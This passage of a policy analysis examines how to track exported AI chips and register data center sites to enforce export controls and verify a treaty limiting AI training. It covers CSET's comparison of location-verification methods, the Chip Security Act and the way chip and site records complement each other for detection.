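
The most thorough public assessment is CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (September 2026), by Jacob Feldgoise, Kyle Miller and Hanna Dohmen. It examines which ways of locating exported chips would help BIS enforce export controls, and at what cost. Feldgoise explained the results in an interview with Tavenner on October 30.

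The researchers sorted the methods into five families and judged each by four criteria: whether a method is verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable.

| Family | How it locates a chip | Meets all four criteria? |
|---|---|---|
| Physical inspections | Inspectors visit the site | Yes |
| Mail-in inspections | The owner sends chips in for examination | No |
| Video inspections | Inspectors look at the chips remotely | No |
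| Inventory management tools | Software reports which chips a site has | No |
| Geolocation | GPS, the structure of the network around the chip, or ping times | Only ping-based verification |

All the methods that failed were too weak on security, and some also fell short on verifiability or accuracy. Fleet Intelligence, which is partly an inventory tool, shares some of their weakness if its location estimate relies on data from a server that the customer controls. Timing from independent landmarks would be harder to falsify.

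In a companion article on costs, CSET simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare the two methods that passed, physical inspections and ping-based verification. For each scenario, it modeled each method's cost and the number of diverted chips the method would be expected to detect. Physical inspections never detected more diverted chips per dollar than ping-based verification in the simulations.

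That result is strong evidence about which method is better value. The cost advantage probably comes mainly from scale. Once the landmark servers are running, checking another thousand chips costs little, whereas inspectors have to make more visits. The result is less informative about how many chips either method would catch, since a method can make more detections per dollar and still miss most of the smuggling. Nobody knows how much diversion occurs. Indictments and journalists' investigations have exposed more than ten smuggling schemes, but Feldgoise suggests that perhaps 50 percent or 90 percent of the smuggling is still hidden.

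CSET concludes that the US government could deploy location verification at a "feasible but non-trivial cost". It expects that chips found outside their intended locations would give investigators leads, and that smugglers would have to spend money to get around the system. Feldgoise thinks this expense could deter some smuggling, but does not think anyone can know how much.

People still have to follow up on leads. Suppose BIS monitors 100,000 exported chips, and smugglers have diverted 1,000 of them, all of which fail the location check. Suppose 3 percent of the other chips also fail on a given day because of repairs, network faults or a power cut. BIS would then have 3,970 failures to explain, and only about one in four would involve a diverted chip. This hypothetical example shows why CSET wants physical inspections to supplement the pings. Inspectors with a small budget can do much more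 by visiting only suspicious sites than by choosing sites without leads.

The CSET researchers also argue that the method's significant shortcomings have received too little attention. It is accurate only to within 20 miles, so it can't reliably distinguish neighboring data centers. It also can't locate a chip that has no power or show who is using a chip. Voltgrid News reports a warning that well-resourced adversaries could make a chip appear to be in a permitted location.

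CSET's advice on running the system matters at least as much as its choice of method. It recommends that one body, which could be BIS, the chip designers or a trusted third party, should know the intended location of every chip and report any that are elsewhere, even after the chips have changed hands several times. That body would in effect be keeping a registry of exported chips. This would also fix a weakness of the last-holder rule, under which a seller's responsibility ends once a buyer, honest or not, has signed for the chip.

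CSET proposes that a third party certified by BIS operate the landmark servers, to avoid conflicts of interest. Nvidia, by contrast, runs Fleet Intelligence itself, so it checks its own customers. It has reasons to prevent a scandal, but it loses a customer's business whenever it reports that customer.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would turn these ideas into a legal duty. The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a revised version 42–0 on March 26, 2026, according to the think tank American Compass. That version would make the Commerce Department, which includes BIS, require a "chip security mechanism" for covered chips that are exported, re-exported or transferred within a foreign country. The mechanism would have to make it possible to verify reliably, "to the maximum extent practicable", whether a chip has been illegally diverted to a country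 of concern.

The Act lets the Commerce Department choose the mechanism, which may be software, firmware, hardware or a physical measure. Rehman counts about four options in the text, any one of which would be sufficient. They include ping-based verification and periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's approved site, so the department could comply without using pings. It could even choose a form of inventory reporting that CSET considers insecure, although critics could object that this fails the Act's requirement of "reliable verification."

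The department would have one year from enactment to impose the requirement, using techniques that are "feasible and appropriate" on the date of enactment. This favors existing methods over new hardware. CSET's proposal would fit this timetable reasonably well. BIS would first let each company use any method that met the four criteria. After a testing period, it could keep that approach or mandate the methods that worked best.

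Rehman, who has no legal training and describes the analysis as a quick reading, criticizes the text for requiring only "periodic" audits, because an owner who knew the date could prepare. Nuclear inspectors avoid this problem by coming at random or at very short notice. Rehman also thinks the deadlines are far too long and notes that they were shorter in the 2025 version, though the department is free to act sooner. The audit problem is more serious, because a predictable inspection loses much of its value however soon it begins.

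The Act also covers less than a general chip-tracking system would, because it concerns only chips that go abroad, and most AI computing power is in the United States. As worded, it would seem to cover a chip already in a foreign data center only if the owner re-exported or transferred it.

As of December 4, 2026, the Chip Security Act was not yet law, but Congress was close to adopting it. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Banks, 2026) reported in July that Senate leaders planned to put it into the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defense bill, along with two other bills on chips and chipmaking equipment. Semafor later reported that the White House opposed all three. On December 3, Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach them. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes Scott as the last lawmaker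 whose approval was needed, since House and Senate leaders had already agreed. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than half a century, so the Act is likely to take effect if it stays in the text. The Commerce Department's deadline would then fall around the end of 2027.

### Objections to tracking chips

The Semiconductor Industry Association, which represents chip companies including Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Representative Bill Foster, a Democratic cosponsor of the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had reacted to the idea in technical discussions with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Rep. Foster Chip-Tracking Mandates Were Feasible, Report Says* (2026).

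Foster has an interest in the bill, and Nvidia's representatives put nothing in writing. Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked for confirmation. It had told Reuters that Fleet Intelligence could indicate which country chips were in, but would not elaborate on whether that could prevent smuggling. Still, Nvidia now requires some of its customers to use a location tool, which supports Foster's account because the company probably wouldn't do this if finding a chip's country were infeasible. It is fairer to call verification untested, at least when it relies on pings and has to cover millions of chips whose owners don't want to cooperate. The testing period that CSET recommends would address that criticism.

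The association also joined TechNet, a technology industry group, in a letter to the House Foreign Affairs Committee. Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* quotes their request for a "comprehensive technical feasibility and standardization review process" before any legislation. Such a review could improve the rules, but smuggling would continue in the meantime. The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that supports the Act, cites an estimate that 140,000 advanced chips were smuggled into China in 2024.

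Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues more broadly that real-time tracking would need vast infrastructure and international cooperation that doesn't exist, and that a location means little without context. A chip in Singapore might be running cloud services for an American company or be part of a cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China. The second point is correct, and better timing won't solve the problem. The first sets the standard too high, because enforcing export controls doesn't require following each chip minute by minute. For the Act's purposes, BIS needs to know whether someone has moved the chip to a forbidden country, and an occasional ping showing that the chip is still in Singapore is enough.

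Other critics fear that the technology would give the US government, or hackers, a way into the chips. On July 31, 2025, China's cyber regulator summoned Nvidia over what it called "serious security issues" with the H20, a chip made for the Chinese market. The regulator claimed that American experts had revealed location tracking and remote shutdown in Nvidia's chips (quoted in Schneier, 2025, *China Accuses Nvidia of Putting Backdoors into Their Chips*). According to Transformer, Nvidia sees worries about backdoors and about tracking as the same problem, because both make foreign customers trust it less and could reduce its market share.

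Supporters answer that a chip can prove its location without a backdoor or remote off switch, and that the Act requires neither. The Center for AI Safety adds that the software would not let anyone see what models a chip is training or what data it is processing, and that chip operators already track far more revealing things, such as power consumption. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* outlines a more private version, in which the chip contacts the landmark without identifying itself, works out its own position and then reports only that it is in a permitted area.

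This reply is convincing for a minimal ping system, which needs a signature and a time. It is weaker for Fleet Intelligence, which sends Nvidia a continuous stream of data on how customers use their chips. Nvidia has published the agent's source code, so customers can check what it collects, and says that the agent can't change anything on the server. But this may not satisfy a foreign government that distrusts the United States. It would also have to trust every later update, which is easier if the program does only one small thing.

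Sellers have a more practical worry about delays. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an Illinois company with an Asian hub in Malaysia, told Martin that honest customers there who had already passed background checks now faced a new layer of compliance. He was still willing to adopt Fleet Intelligence if it helped those customers get approval to buy chips. Companies in that position may come to see location checks as something they must accept to get an export license, and they have more reason to keep their chips responding to the checks than companies that gain nothing from doing so.

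## The case for registering sites

A site registry doesn't depend on chips having a secret key or location software, because operators fill in the entries and inspectors check them by visiting. It also needs far fewer records than a chip registry. On November 27, 2026, the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the US government's energy statistics agency, proposed an annual survey of every data center of 1 megawatt or more. Voltgrid News' *EIA Proposes Data Center Energy Survey* (2026) puts the number of filers at 1,400. Some filers may run several data centers, but the list would still be short. A chip registry would need 30,000 entries for the fictional Ohio site alone.

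Large sites are also slow to build and nearly impossible to move. A developer has to find land, get permits and arrange a power supply before the first chip arrives, and each step leaves a record with someone other than the developer. A few trucks could take the chips out of the Ohio site in a night, but not its 50-megawatt power supply, and the chips would need a similar supply elsewhere before they could all run again.

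An annual site list would go out of date much more slowly than an annual chip list, but it could still miss a good deal of construction. FERC's *Reliability Standard(s) Pertaining to Computational Load Integration* (2026), an order from the US agency that regulates interstate electricity, cites a warning from NERC, the body that writes reliability standards for the North American grid, that the new large customers "are substantially larger and constructed more quickly than prior loads".

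### What the building adds

Whether 20,000 chips can train one model together depends on the cables between them. Scher and Thiergart propose limiting these connections as a control. In their example, 128 chips have fast connections to each other but a very slow connection to the outside. The group could still answer users' questions, because text takes little bandwidth, but it couldn't efficiently join a distributed training run, which has to exchange far more data. Inspectors with physical access could check the limit without seeing any code. A chip registry would show the same 128 entries whether or not the limit was in place.

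The site is also where an overseer can check what chips are doing. Scher and Thiergart describe "compute accounting", in which a data center logs its chips' work, lets a verifier test the log, and then shows that too few chip-hours remain unexplained for a forbidden training run. The Ohio site shows how demanding this is. Its 43,000 H100-equivalents provide about 31 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. Suppose the operator can account for 95 percent of them, and each chip performs 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, roughly 40 percent of an H100's peak at 16-bit precision. Then:

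unexplained operations = 1.55 million chip-hours × 3,600 seconds × 4 × 10¹⁴ ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁴

The draft treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would prohibit training runs above 10²⁴ operations. The unexplained 5 percent of Northfield's chip-hours would be enough for two such runs, and Northfield would have to account for about 98 percent to rule out even one. A verifier can use a site registry to identify which operators must provide a log and how many chip-hours each log should cover, but the registry doesn't show how those chip-hours were used.

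Joseph Hoefer, a government relations strategist, argues more broadly in Tech Policy Press that a chip's location means little unless overseers also know about the facility that houses it. He concludes that Congress should focus on who acquires chips and how they use them, by vetting customers better, overseeing resellers more closely and monitoring cloud infrastructure more.

A regulator could add the tenant and the network to every chip entry, so this argument is not a reason to replace chip records with site records. But recording those facts once for the building takes much less work than recording them for each of 30,000 chips, and the operator is most likely to know them.

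### Chips that can't report their own location

Scher and Thiergart point out that physical inspections could begin immediately, whereas remote verification would need new chips or a second processor installed beside existing ones. A system that relied on remote checks would miss many chips already in use, including all 30,000 at the Ohio site. The site's H100s are too old for Nvidia's signed checks, and Nvidia's software doesn't cover Google's TPUs.

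A data center's declaration covers all of its AI chips on the same form. The operator can report an H100 that is in the building today without knowing who first bought it in 2023 or how many resellers handled it. The operator can also report processors that a cloud company designs for its own use and never sells.

For a treaty, the most important case is Chinese-made chips. A chip registry that covered Huawei would need inspectors in Chinese factories, while a site registry could start with a declared list of the data centers where Huawei's chips are running. China's government would still have to let foreign inspectors into those data centers, and it could leave some of them off the list. But a rival could compare even a partial list with satellite images, and compiling the list wouldn't depend on any feature of the chips.

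### Cluster reporting under Executive Order 14110

The United States came closest to a registry of AI sites in 2023. Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on October 30 of that year, directed the Commerce Department to require anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a potential large-scale computing cluster to report its existence, location and computing power. The order did not require records of individual chips.

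Until the department wrote its own definition, a cluster counted if its machines were in one data center, its network ran at more than 100 gigabits per second, and it could in theory perform 10²⁰ operations per second for AI training. An H100 performs about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations per second at 8-bit precision and half as many at 16-bit, so the threshold was equivalent to 50,000 to 100,000 H100s, depending on the precision. Few if any clusters were that large in 2023, and the Ohio site, with 43,000 H100-equivalents, would not have had to report.

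In September 2024, BIS proposed a rule that would have required companies to notify it every quarter if they had acquired such a cluster or planned to within six months, and to answer its follow-up questions within 30 days. The proposal kept the threshold of 10²⁰ operations per second but raised the one for network speed to 300 gigabits per second. The rule had not been finalized when President Trump revoked the executive order on January 20, 2025, and neither the rule nor the order is in force.

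This history supports the sites-first view in one respect. When the US government first wanted to know where the largest AI clusters were, it asked their owners, and it could write the request in a few lines because the owners were few and mostly well known. But the threshold was set for frontier training, so a country trying to hide 20 clusters of 5,000 chips would have stayed far below it at every site.

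### Energy rules that list data centers

Most current reporting rules for data centers concern electricity and water. The European Union's are the most developed. Under its 2023 Energy Efficiency Directive, operators of data centers with at least 500 kilowatts of installed computing equipment report every year to an EU database, giving each site's owner, operator, location, power capacity, energy use and water use. Data centers that serve only defense or civil protection are exempt. The public sees only totals for each country and for the EU.

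The 500-kilowatt threshold is low enough to matter for AI oversight. At the 1.2 kilowatts per H100 in Scher and Thiergart's example, it corresponds to about 400 chips, so operators would have to report each of their 6-megawatt hidden clusters. But the form has no field for AI chips, so an official reading an entry couldn't tell an AI cluster from a bank's servers. The European Commission proposed more disclosure rules in September 2026, but these too concern energy and water, according to DCD's *European Commission proposes energy and water efficiency disclosure rules for data centers*.

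Two American states adopted data center laws in 2026. New Jersey's took effect on August 27 and requires every data center in the state to report its energy and water use to the utility regulator every six months, according to McKillop and McGowan (2026), in *New Jersey Enacts Water and Energy Reporting Requirements for Data Centers*. Those that had operated for at least a year had to file by November. Florida's law has applied since July 1 and deals mainly with electricity costs, water permits and local planning. FSU College of Law's *Florida's New Data Center Framework* notes that it also addresses certain foreign ownership and control, which is closer to what an overseer of AI would ask about.

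The most ambitious American plans come from organizations that run or supervise the grid. NERC (2026) proposed two new types of registered company, the Computational Load Owner and the Computational Load Operator. In July, FERC ordered NERC to submit reliability standards for these loads by December 31, 2026, and said it expected the registration criteria by the same date. Patel (2026), in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*, reports that NERC and PJM, the largest US grid operator, sent separate proposals to federal regulators in November. PJM also wants its own registry of new customers with a peak demand of at least 50 megawatts. Aton (2026), in *PJM proposes data center registry with teeth*, explains that from June 2027, PJM could cut power to any of these customers without their own generation when supplies ran short.

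| Rule | Which sites it covers | What it records | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU energy database | 500 kilowatts of computing equipment or more | Owner, operator, location, power capacity, energy and water use | In force |
| New Jersey law | Every data center in the state | Energy and water use, twice a year | In force |
| NERC registration | Computing loads of 50 megawatts or more on high-voltage lines | Owner and operator | Submitted to federal regulators |
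| PJM registry | New customers of 50 megawatts or more, in 13 states | Location, service area, own power supply | Proposed |
| EIA survey | 1 megawatt or more, nationwide | Energy use at each facility, annually | Open for comment until January 26, 2027 |
| Barragán–Beyer bill | AI data centers above 50 megawatts | Environmental footprint, annually | Bill in Congress |

Only the bill in the last row is specific to AI. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026) describes it as requiring reports to the Environmental Protection Agency. FERC's order cites a NERC proposal that defines a computational load as power demand from information technology equipment, "such as servers, storage, and networking hardware". That definition also covers cryptocurrency mines and ordinary cloud computing.

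The thresholds also serve other purposes. NERC's first draft, in April 2026, covered loads of 20 megawatts or more (Climate Solutions Law, *Proposed “Computational Load Entity” Criteria Posted for Comments*, 2026). By October, the proposed standards applied only to loads of 50 megawatts or more (Walton, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*, 2026). The higher threshold may be sensible for preventing blackouts, but it would exempt a cluster of 30,000 H100s, which would draw about 36 megawatts at 1.2 kilowatts each. AI overseers could start from these lists, which give addresses and responsible companies, but would need a lower threshold and a question about chips.

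### Export rules that depend on the data center

The US Data Center Validated End User program is the existing rule most like a site registry that also covers chips. It took effect on October 2, 2024. BIS approves a foreign data center in advance, and American exporters can then ship chips there under a general authorization instead of getting a license for each sale, according to the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg. In exchange, the site must meet physical security and cybersecurity standards. It must also keep inventory logs and report twice a year, as Avellar and Grunewald wrote in September 2026.

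Avellar and Grunewald note that the ordinary recordkeeping rules don't require inventory logs, so BIS usually can't compare what a buyer has received with what it still has. A validated site's report makes that comparison possible. The operator also has a reason to report accurately, because it could lose its faster access to chips. But an operator has to apply for validated status, and a company planning to divert chips is unlikely to volunteer for regular reporting.

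The program's terms may have changed recently. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 revised the authorizations for validated data centers (Hogan Lovells, *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors*, 2025), but BIS rescinded most of the rule in November 2026.

The BIS rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 goes further in treating the data center as the thing to control. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, BIS advised in 2009 and confirmed in 2014 that its export rules did not cover providing cloud computing capacity. Companies in China could therefore rent chips abroad that they weren't allowed to import. BIS (2026) says the new rule aligns its treatment of remote access with existing controls on shipments.

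Under the new rule, whether an export is lawful can depend on the other chips in the data center. Suppose an exporter knows that its H100s will go into a data center that serves Chinese companies. If the data center provides those companies with 700 H100s in total, it is below the threshold of about 760 and this control doesn't apply. If it provides 800, the exporter needs a license, even to ship the same chips to the same address. The count can also span several sites if, as Morrison Foerster explains, their networks let them pool computing work and operate as one, and no chip-level record would reveal that link.

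The rule will probably give BIS a partial list of foreign sites, although it doesn't create a site registry. Data centers that already provide this much computing power to the companies in question have 90 days to get a license if they want to continue, with a deadline of February 17, 2027. EconoTimes' *U.S. Extends Advanced Computing Controls to Data Centers Worldwide* (2026) reports that data centers must also check their customers for direct or indirect ownership ties to the restricted countries. Exports to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now also need licenses. American-headquartered companies are exempt there only if BIS receives the required reports. The list will be incomplete because it depends on companies recognizing that the rule applies to them and coming forward.

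### Testing a declaration from outside

People who don't work for a large data center's operator have evidence of the site, which is the best reason to think a site registry could be accurate. No comparable evidence exists for a single chip.

| Evidence | Who has it | What it can test | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land records and permits | Local, state or national authorities | Address, developer, planned size | Later changes, and what goes inside |
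| Grid connection | Utility or grid operator | The most power the site can take from the grid | Power generated on site |
| Electricity meter | Utility | Power actually used | Whether the servers run AI |
| Satellite images | Anyone who buys them | Construction dates, building size, cooling equipment | Everything indoors |

Land and permit records appear before a site is declared. DCD's *US considering 35 data center-related developments on public land, land records say* counted 17 developments related to data center campuses and 13 related to broader AI infrastructure. A registry official could note each one and expect a declaration later. Some projects never go ahead, so a missing declaration would be a reason to ask questions, not proof of concealment.

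Satellite images show whether construction happened. Epoch AI's analysts also look at the cooling equipment outside the buildings. Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so the equipment's capacity suggests how much power the site can handle. This works even before the site is running, when a meter would show almost nothing.

Metered power is the most direct test of whether a site is operating. The utility already needs accurate measurements to bill for electricity and keep the grid stable. On July 22, 2026, data centers in Northern Virginia tripped offline, and 3.8 gigawatts of demand disappeared. Howland (2026), in *PJM eyes data center, crypto reliability requirements*, reports that PJM called it the largest such event in its history. Grid companies are likely to collect better data from now on, because NERC (2026) issued an alert telling them to act on the modeling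 and study of computing loads and on the instruments that record how these loads behave.

The Ohio site shows how precise a power check could be. Epoch AI's figures for two large sites work out to about 0.86 kilowatts per H100-equivalent at Colossus 2 and 1.27 at New Carlisle. At those rates, the declared 43,000 H100-equivalents should need between 37 and 55 megawatts. If the equipment used 80 megawatts, almost certainly either the declaration would be wrong or the building would contain many other computers.

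Now suppose the reading is 50 megawatts, the capacity on the form. That fits anything from 39,000 to 58,000 H100-equivalents, so Northfield could have 15,000 more than it declared without raising suspicion. Knowing the exact chip models would narrow the range. A low reading is harder to interpret, because chips that have left the building and chips that are switched off both use no power. The meter also can't reliably show what the chips are doing. Scher and Thiergart expect it would be difficult to classify chips' work from power consumption if a state was trying to disguise it.

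All this evidence is more useful for domestic oversight than for a treaty. An American regulator can demand records from an American utility, which gains little by lying for a customer. Under a treaty, the suspected government may own the utility and issue the permits, so satellite images are the only source in the table that a rival can obtain for itself.

### Sites that nobody declares

Nobody in the published debate appears to argue for registering sites alone. Scher and Thiergart want monitoring to cover both chips and data centers, with chips first. Hoefer makes the argument about context but doesn't propose a site registry. The closest policy to sites-only registration was Executive Order 14110, which focused on the largest computing clusters belonging to companies the government could already identify.

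A site registry lists only what operators declare. If Northfield truthfully declared its Ohio site but not a second building with 5,000 H100s, its entry would be accurate, but the registry would omit the second building. That building would use about 6 megawatts, too little for PJM's registry or NERC's proposed standards to cover. A 1-megawatt threshold would make the omission illegal, but the registry still wouldn't show the building.

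Outside evidence is also much more useful for checking a declared site than for finding an undeclared one, especially a small one. An official checking DC-0417 needs the readings from one known address, but to find the second building, the official would have to search among all the factories, warehouses and ordinary data centers that use a similar amount of power. A building with its own generators might not appear in the utility's records.

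The draft superintelligence treaty therefore supplements mandatory reporting with power monitoring, intelligence gathering, whistleblowers and challenge inspections (visits to places where an inspector suspects a violation). It also includes supply-chain tracking, which could expose Northfield even if no one found the building. If sellers' records showed that Northfield had bought 35,000 chips but its only declared site held 30,000, an inspector could ask where the other 5,000 were.

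## The case for keeping both records

Overseers would find Northfield's 5,000 missing chips only by comparing its purchases with its site declaration, because neither looks suspicious alone. Three recent works on international agreements combine information about chips and sites, but they differ in how much detail they call for.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* is the most demanding proposal. Under this draft treaty, each government would have 120 days to bring every cluster above the 16-H100 limit into declared facilities and submit a register of those clusters. The register would list each cluster's location, the type and number of its chips, their serial numbers where available, and the connections between them. Governments would update it at least every 90 days. Inspectors would also track each new chip from fabrication until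 it reached a declared facility. If a serial number recorded at the factory never appeared in any facility's entry, someone would have to explain where the chip went.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper for the research organization RAND based on 18 expert interviews, asks for less. It concerns rules on AI projects that use thousands of chips for months. Companies would declare which large clusters they own and how they use them. A chip registry is one way to report ownership, but Baker and colleagues think declaring individual chips is helpful but not strictly necessary.

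### Layers of verification

Baker and colleagues propose six layers of checks on these declarations. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that tap the network between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three rely on people: whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. The layers are largely independent, and each could in principle verify compliance on its own, so a state that defeated one would still have to defeat the others.

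Site declarations are among the things the layers check, and chip tracking is one tool for finding hidden clusters, so neither record is itself a layer. To track chips, verifiers would pick some at random and confirm their owners and locations from manufacture to destruction.

Baker and colleagues treat satellite images and inspections of suspected sites only as supplements, because a capable state could get around them. But avoiding one check can expose a state to another. A state that built a data center underwater to hide it from satellites might have to hire one of the few companies with experience of such projects, and an employee there could report the project.

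Adding safeguards doesn't help much if they all cover the same way of cheating. A cheating state could misuse a declared cluster or build an undeclared one, and Baker and colleagues assume it would choose whichever was less likely to be detected. If overseers would detect 90 percent of violations at declared sites but only 30 percent of hidden clusters, the state would hide its cluster, and the overall chance of detection would be about 30 percent. Raising the detection rate at declared sites to 99 percent would not change that. This simple rule ignores the possibility that a state could split a violation between declared and hidden clusters. Still, it gives a good reason to keep both records, since a site registry mainly helps overseers watch declared clusters, while chip tracking can show that some chips never reached one.

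### Three tasks

Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcing an agreement into three tasks and place chip registries under the first. Their policy lists have no separate entry for a site registry, but they expect declarations at the start of the agreement to bring most existing chips under control. The table lists both records under each task.

| Task | What chip tracking contributes | What site registration contributes |
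|---|---|---|
| Keep new chips inside monitored sites | Follows each chip from the factory to its destination | Lists the sites that may receive chips |
| Find existing chips outside monitored sites | Shows roughly how many chips are missing and who bought them | Removes declared sites from the search |
| Stop misuse within monitored sites | Shows which chips should be at the site | Gives inspectors a place to install cameras and meters |

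The first task relies mainly on chip tracking, although overseers also need the site list to distinguish an approved destination from any other address. The third task depends mostly on sites, where Koopmanschap and Barten would use inspectors, cameras, and measurements of power and network traffic. As a last resort, an operator could cut the power to a whole facility from a single point.

The second task needs both records, and even together they may not be enough. A sales record may name the buyer of a missing chip without showing where the chip is now, and a site registry has no entry for an undeclared building. Koopmanschap and Barten expect this task to become unworkable first as violations require less computing power. They warn that overseers who can't find hidden sites will monitor only what companies and governments choose to show them.

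The framework helps show what each record is for, but it isn't independent support for the draft treaty. Koopmanschap and Barten took the three-way division from that treaty and adopted its view of how to monitor sites. Of the eight proposals they compared, only the draft treaty would move chips into monitored facilities, an arrangement their own analysis assumes.

### Would one search be enough?

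Koopmanschap and Barten claim that overseers need to search for hidden sites only once. That claim depends on the first task. If no new chips can reach such sites, good tracking could replace a permanent search. The logic is sound, but its conditions would be hard to meet.

Tracking would have to be nearly perfect to prevent hidden clusters. American production in 2026 is estimated at the equivalent of 6.89 million B300 chips. If tracking lost 0.1 percent of them, about 6,900 would go missing, more than enough for one of Scher and Thiergart's hidden clusters of 5,000. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that someone could take chips during transport, and that this gets easier as the number needed for a violation falls. They also expect secret chip factories to become feasible eventually, though probably not in the next few years.

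Chips would also have to stay where they were. The three tasks cover chips entering monitored sites and the misuse of chips inside them, but none specifically covers chips that someone removes. The draft treaty would also let people keep small numbers of chips outside monitored facilities. Someone could lawfully acquire several small sets and combine them into a hidden cluster after the search. The treaty would require governments to make reasonable efforts to detect this, but not to register every chip held outside monitored facilities.

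More efficient training methods would also make the first search out of date. Suppose the search finds every cluster of at least 10,000 chips, the number needed to train a forbidden model. If training efficiency tripled each year, a hidden cluster of 2,000 chips would be large enough after about a year and a half, and overseers would have to search again for smaller sites. The draft treaty would restrict AI research partly to slow these efficiency gains.

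The first search may also fail. Barnett warns that governments expecting a ban might stockpile chips. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that, even after more tracing, roughly a million of the chips produced so far could remain unaccounted for. Waiting for hidden chips to break wouldn't help much, because at the American supercomputing center's replacement rate of 0.45 percent a year, a cluster of 5,000 would lose about 23 chips annually.

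The draft treaty schedules two years for registering all the clusters it covers, starting with the largest. Satellite monitoring, inspections and interviews would continue after that, mainly to detect secret state projects, so the treaty doesn't rely on a single search. Koopmanschap and Barten also leave open how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement, and neither country is likely to stop searching until it trusts the other's tracking. A more defensible version of their claim is that good tracking would keep the hidden stock from growing much, though overseers would still have to look for it.

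### Substitutes and complements

The value of the second record depends on what it adds to the first. *Informational Substitutes* (Chen and Waggoner, 2017) defines two pieces of information as substitutes if each is worth less once a decision-maker has the other, and as complements if each is worth more. Its example is a commuter deciding whether to take an umbrella. A barometer reading and a cloudy sky are substitutes because they give much the same warning. Temperature and dew point are complements because neither predicts rain very well alone, but rain is likely when the two are close.

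The same test works for oversight tools:

extra detection from the site record = chance of detection with both records − chance with the chip record alone

The two records are substitutes if adding the site record to the chip record improves detection by less than the site record would achieve alone, and complements if it improves detection by more. If the improvement is close to zero, the site record is redundant.

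Suppose, purely for illustration, that checks on the chip record would catch 60 percent of violations and checks on the site record would catch 50 percent. If the checks succeed or fail independently, then:

chance that at least one detects a violation = 1 − (0.4 × 0.5) = 80%

The site record adds 20 percentage points to the share of violations caught. It would catch 50 percent alone, so the two records are partial substitutes even though they are independent. Adding the site record is still valuable because it halves the share of violations that go undetected, from 40 percent to 20 percent.

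This calculation counts only violations that one record could expose without the other, but comparing the records can expose more. *Are You Smarter Than a Random Expert?* (2021) gives an extreme case, which is like tossing two coins and asking whether they match. Seeing one coin doesn't help at all until you see the other.

Northfield's missing chips are closer to this case. Suppose, again for illustration, that each record alone would expose only 10 percent of such diversions, because most false entries look normal, but both together would expose 70 percent. Adding the site record to the chip record would then raise detection by 60 percentage points, six times what the site record would achieve alone, so the two would be strong complements.

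Chip and site records can therefore be substitutes for one purpose and complements for another. Chen and Waggoner show that, in general, no two informative signals are substitutes for every decision. A government can use either a company's chip purchases or its declared sites to judge whether the company has a very large AI business. To find out whether the company has hidden a seventh of its chips, the government needs to compare the two.

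### Two records of one false statement

The gain from a second record depends on where its information comes from. Suppose a front company buys 5,000 chips and tells the seller they are going to a certain data center. The seller copies the address into the chip registry. The company then files a site declaration with the same address and the same number of chips, but sends the chips somewhere else. The two records match because the company supplied the same false information for both.

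In the illustrative case above, the combined chance of detection is 60 percent plus 50 percent, minus the share of violations that both checks would catch:

| Violations that both checks would catch | Detection with both records | Extra from the site record |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 40 points |
| 30% (independent) | 80% | 20 points |
| 40% | 70% | 10 points |
| 50% (complete overlap) | 60% | None |

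In the last row, the site check succeeds only when the chip check would have succeeded anyway. That can happen if both checks test only the same false statement. In the first row, each record reveals what the other misses. A mediocre second source with different weaknesses helps an overseer more than a better one that fails in the same cases.

Duplicate records can also create false confidence. Suppose an overseer believes there is a 10 percent chance that a company is cheating, and honest companies always pass. If the company passes two independent checks, the chance that it is cheating falls to about 2.2 percent. If the second check only repeats the first, the chance is about 4.3 percent, the same as after one check. An overseer who mistook the repeated check for an independent one would underestimate the risk by about half.

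Al Ramiah and colleagues warn that without credible, routine verification, chain-of-custody systems could become "symbolic rather than operational". A site registry has the same weakness, and keeping both records doesn't remove it if neither is verified. Aarne and Petrie propose three kinds of random inspection. Inspectors would check that a registered chip's recorded owner still controlled it, search data centers for clusters missing from the records, and visit chip factories to look for unregistered production. The first kind would probably expose the front company's lie, since the chips wouldn't be at the address the company gave.

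### What the second record costs

Keeping both records means more paperwork for the same companies, which would have to report every replaced chip as well as each site's totals. The draft treaty would also require 14 days' notice and official approval before a government or company moved any chips, and it would count a broken chip as working until officials certified its destruction.

A site registry could be burdensome in a different way. Scher and Thiergart note that it might have to include data centers that have no AI chips yet but could receive them later. At a threshold of 1 megawatt, the registry would then cover thousands or tens of thousands of sites worldwide. Koopmanschap and Barten don't assess legal or commercial obstacles, which they concede could stop an agreement sooner than technical ones.

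A combined record also poses a security risk, because it could help an adversary choose military targets. Baker and colleagues note that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were despite a similar risk. They consider information about who owns AI chips much less sensitive than information about how companies use them.

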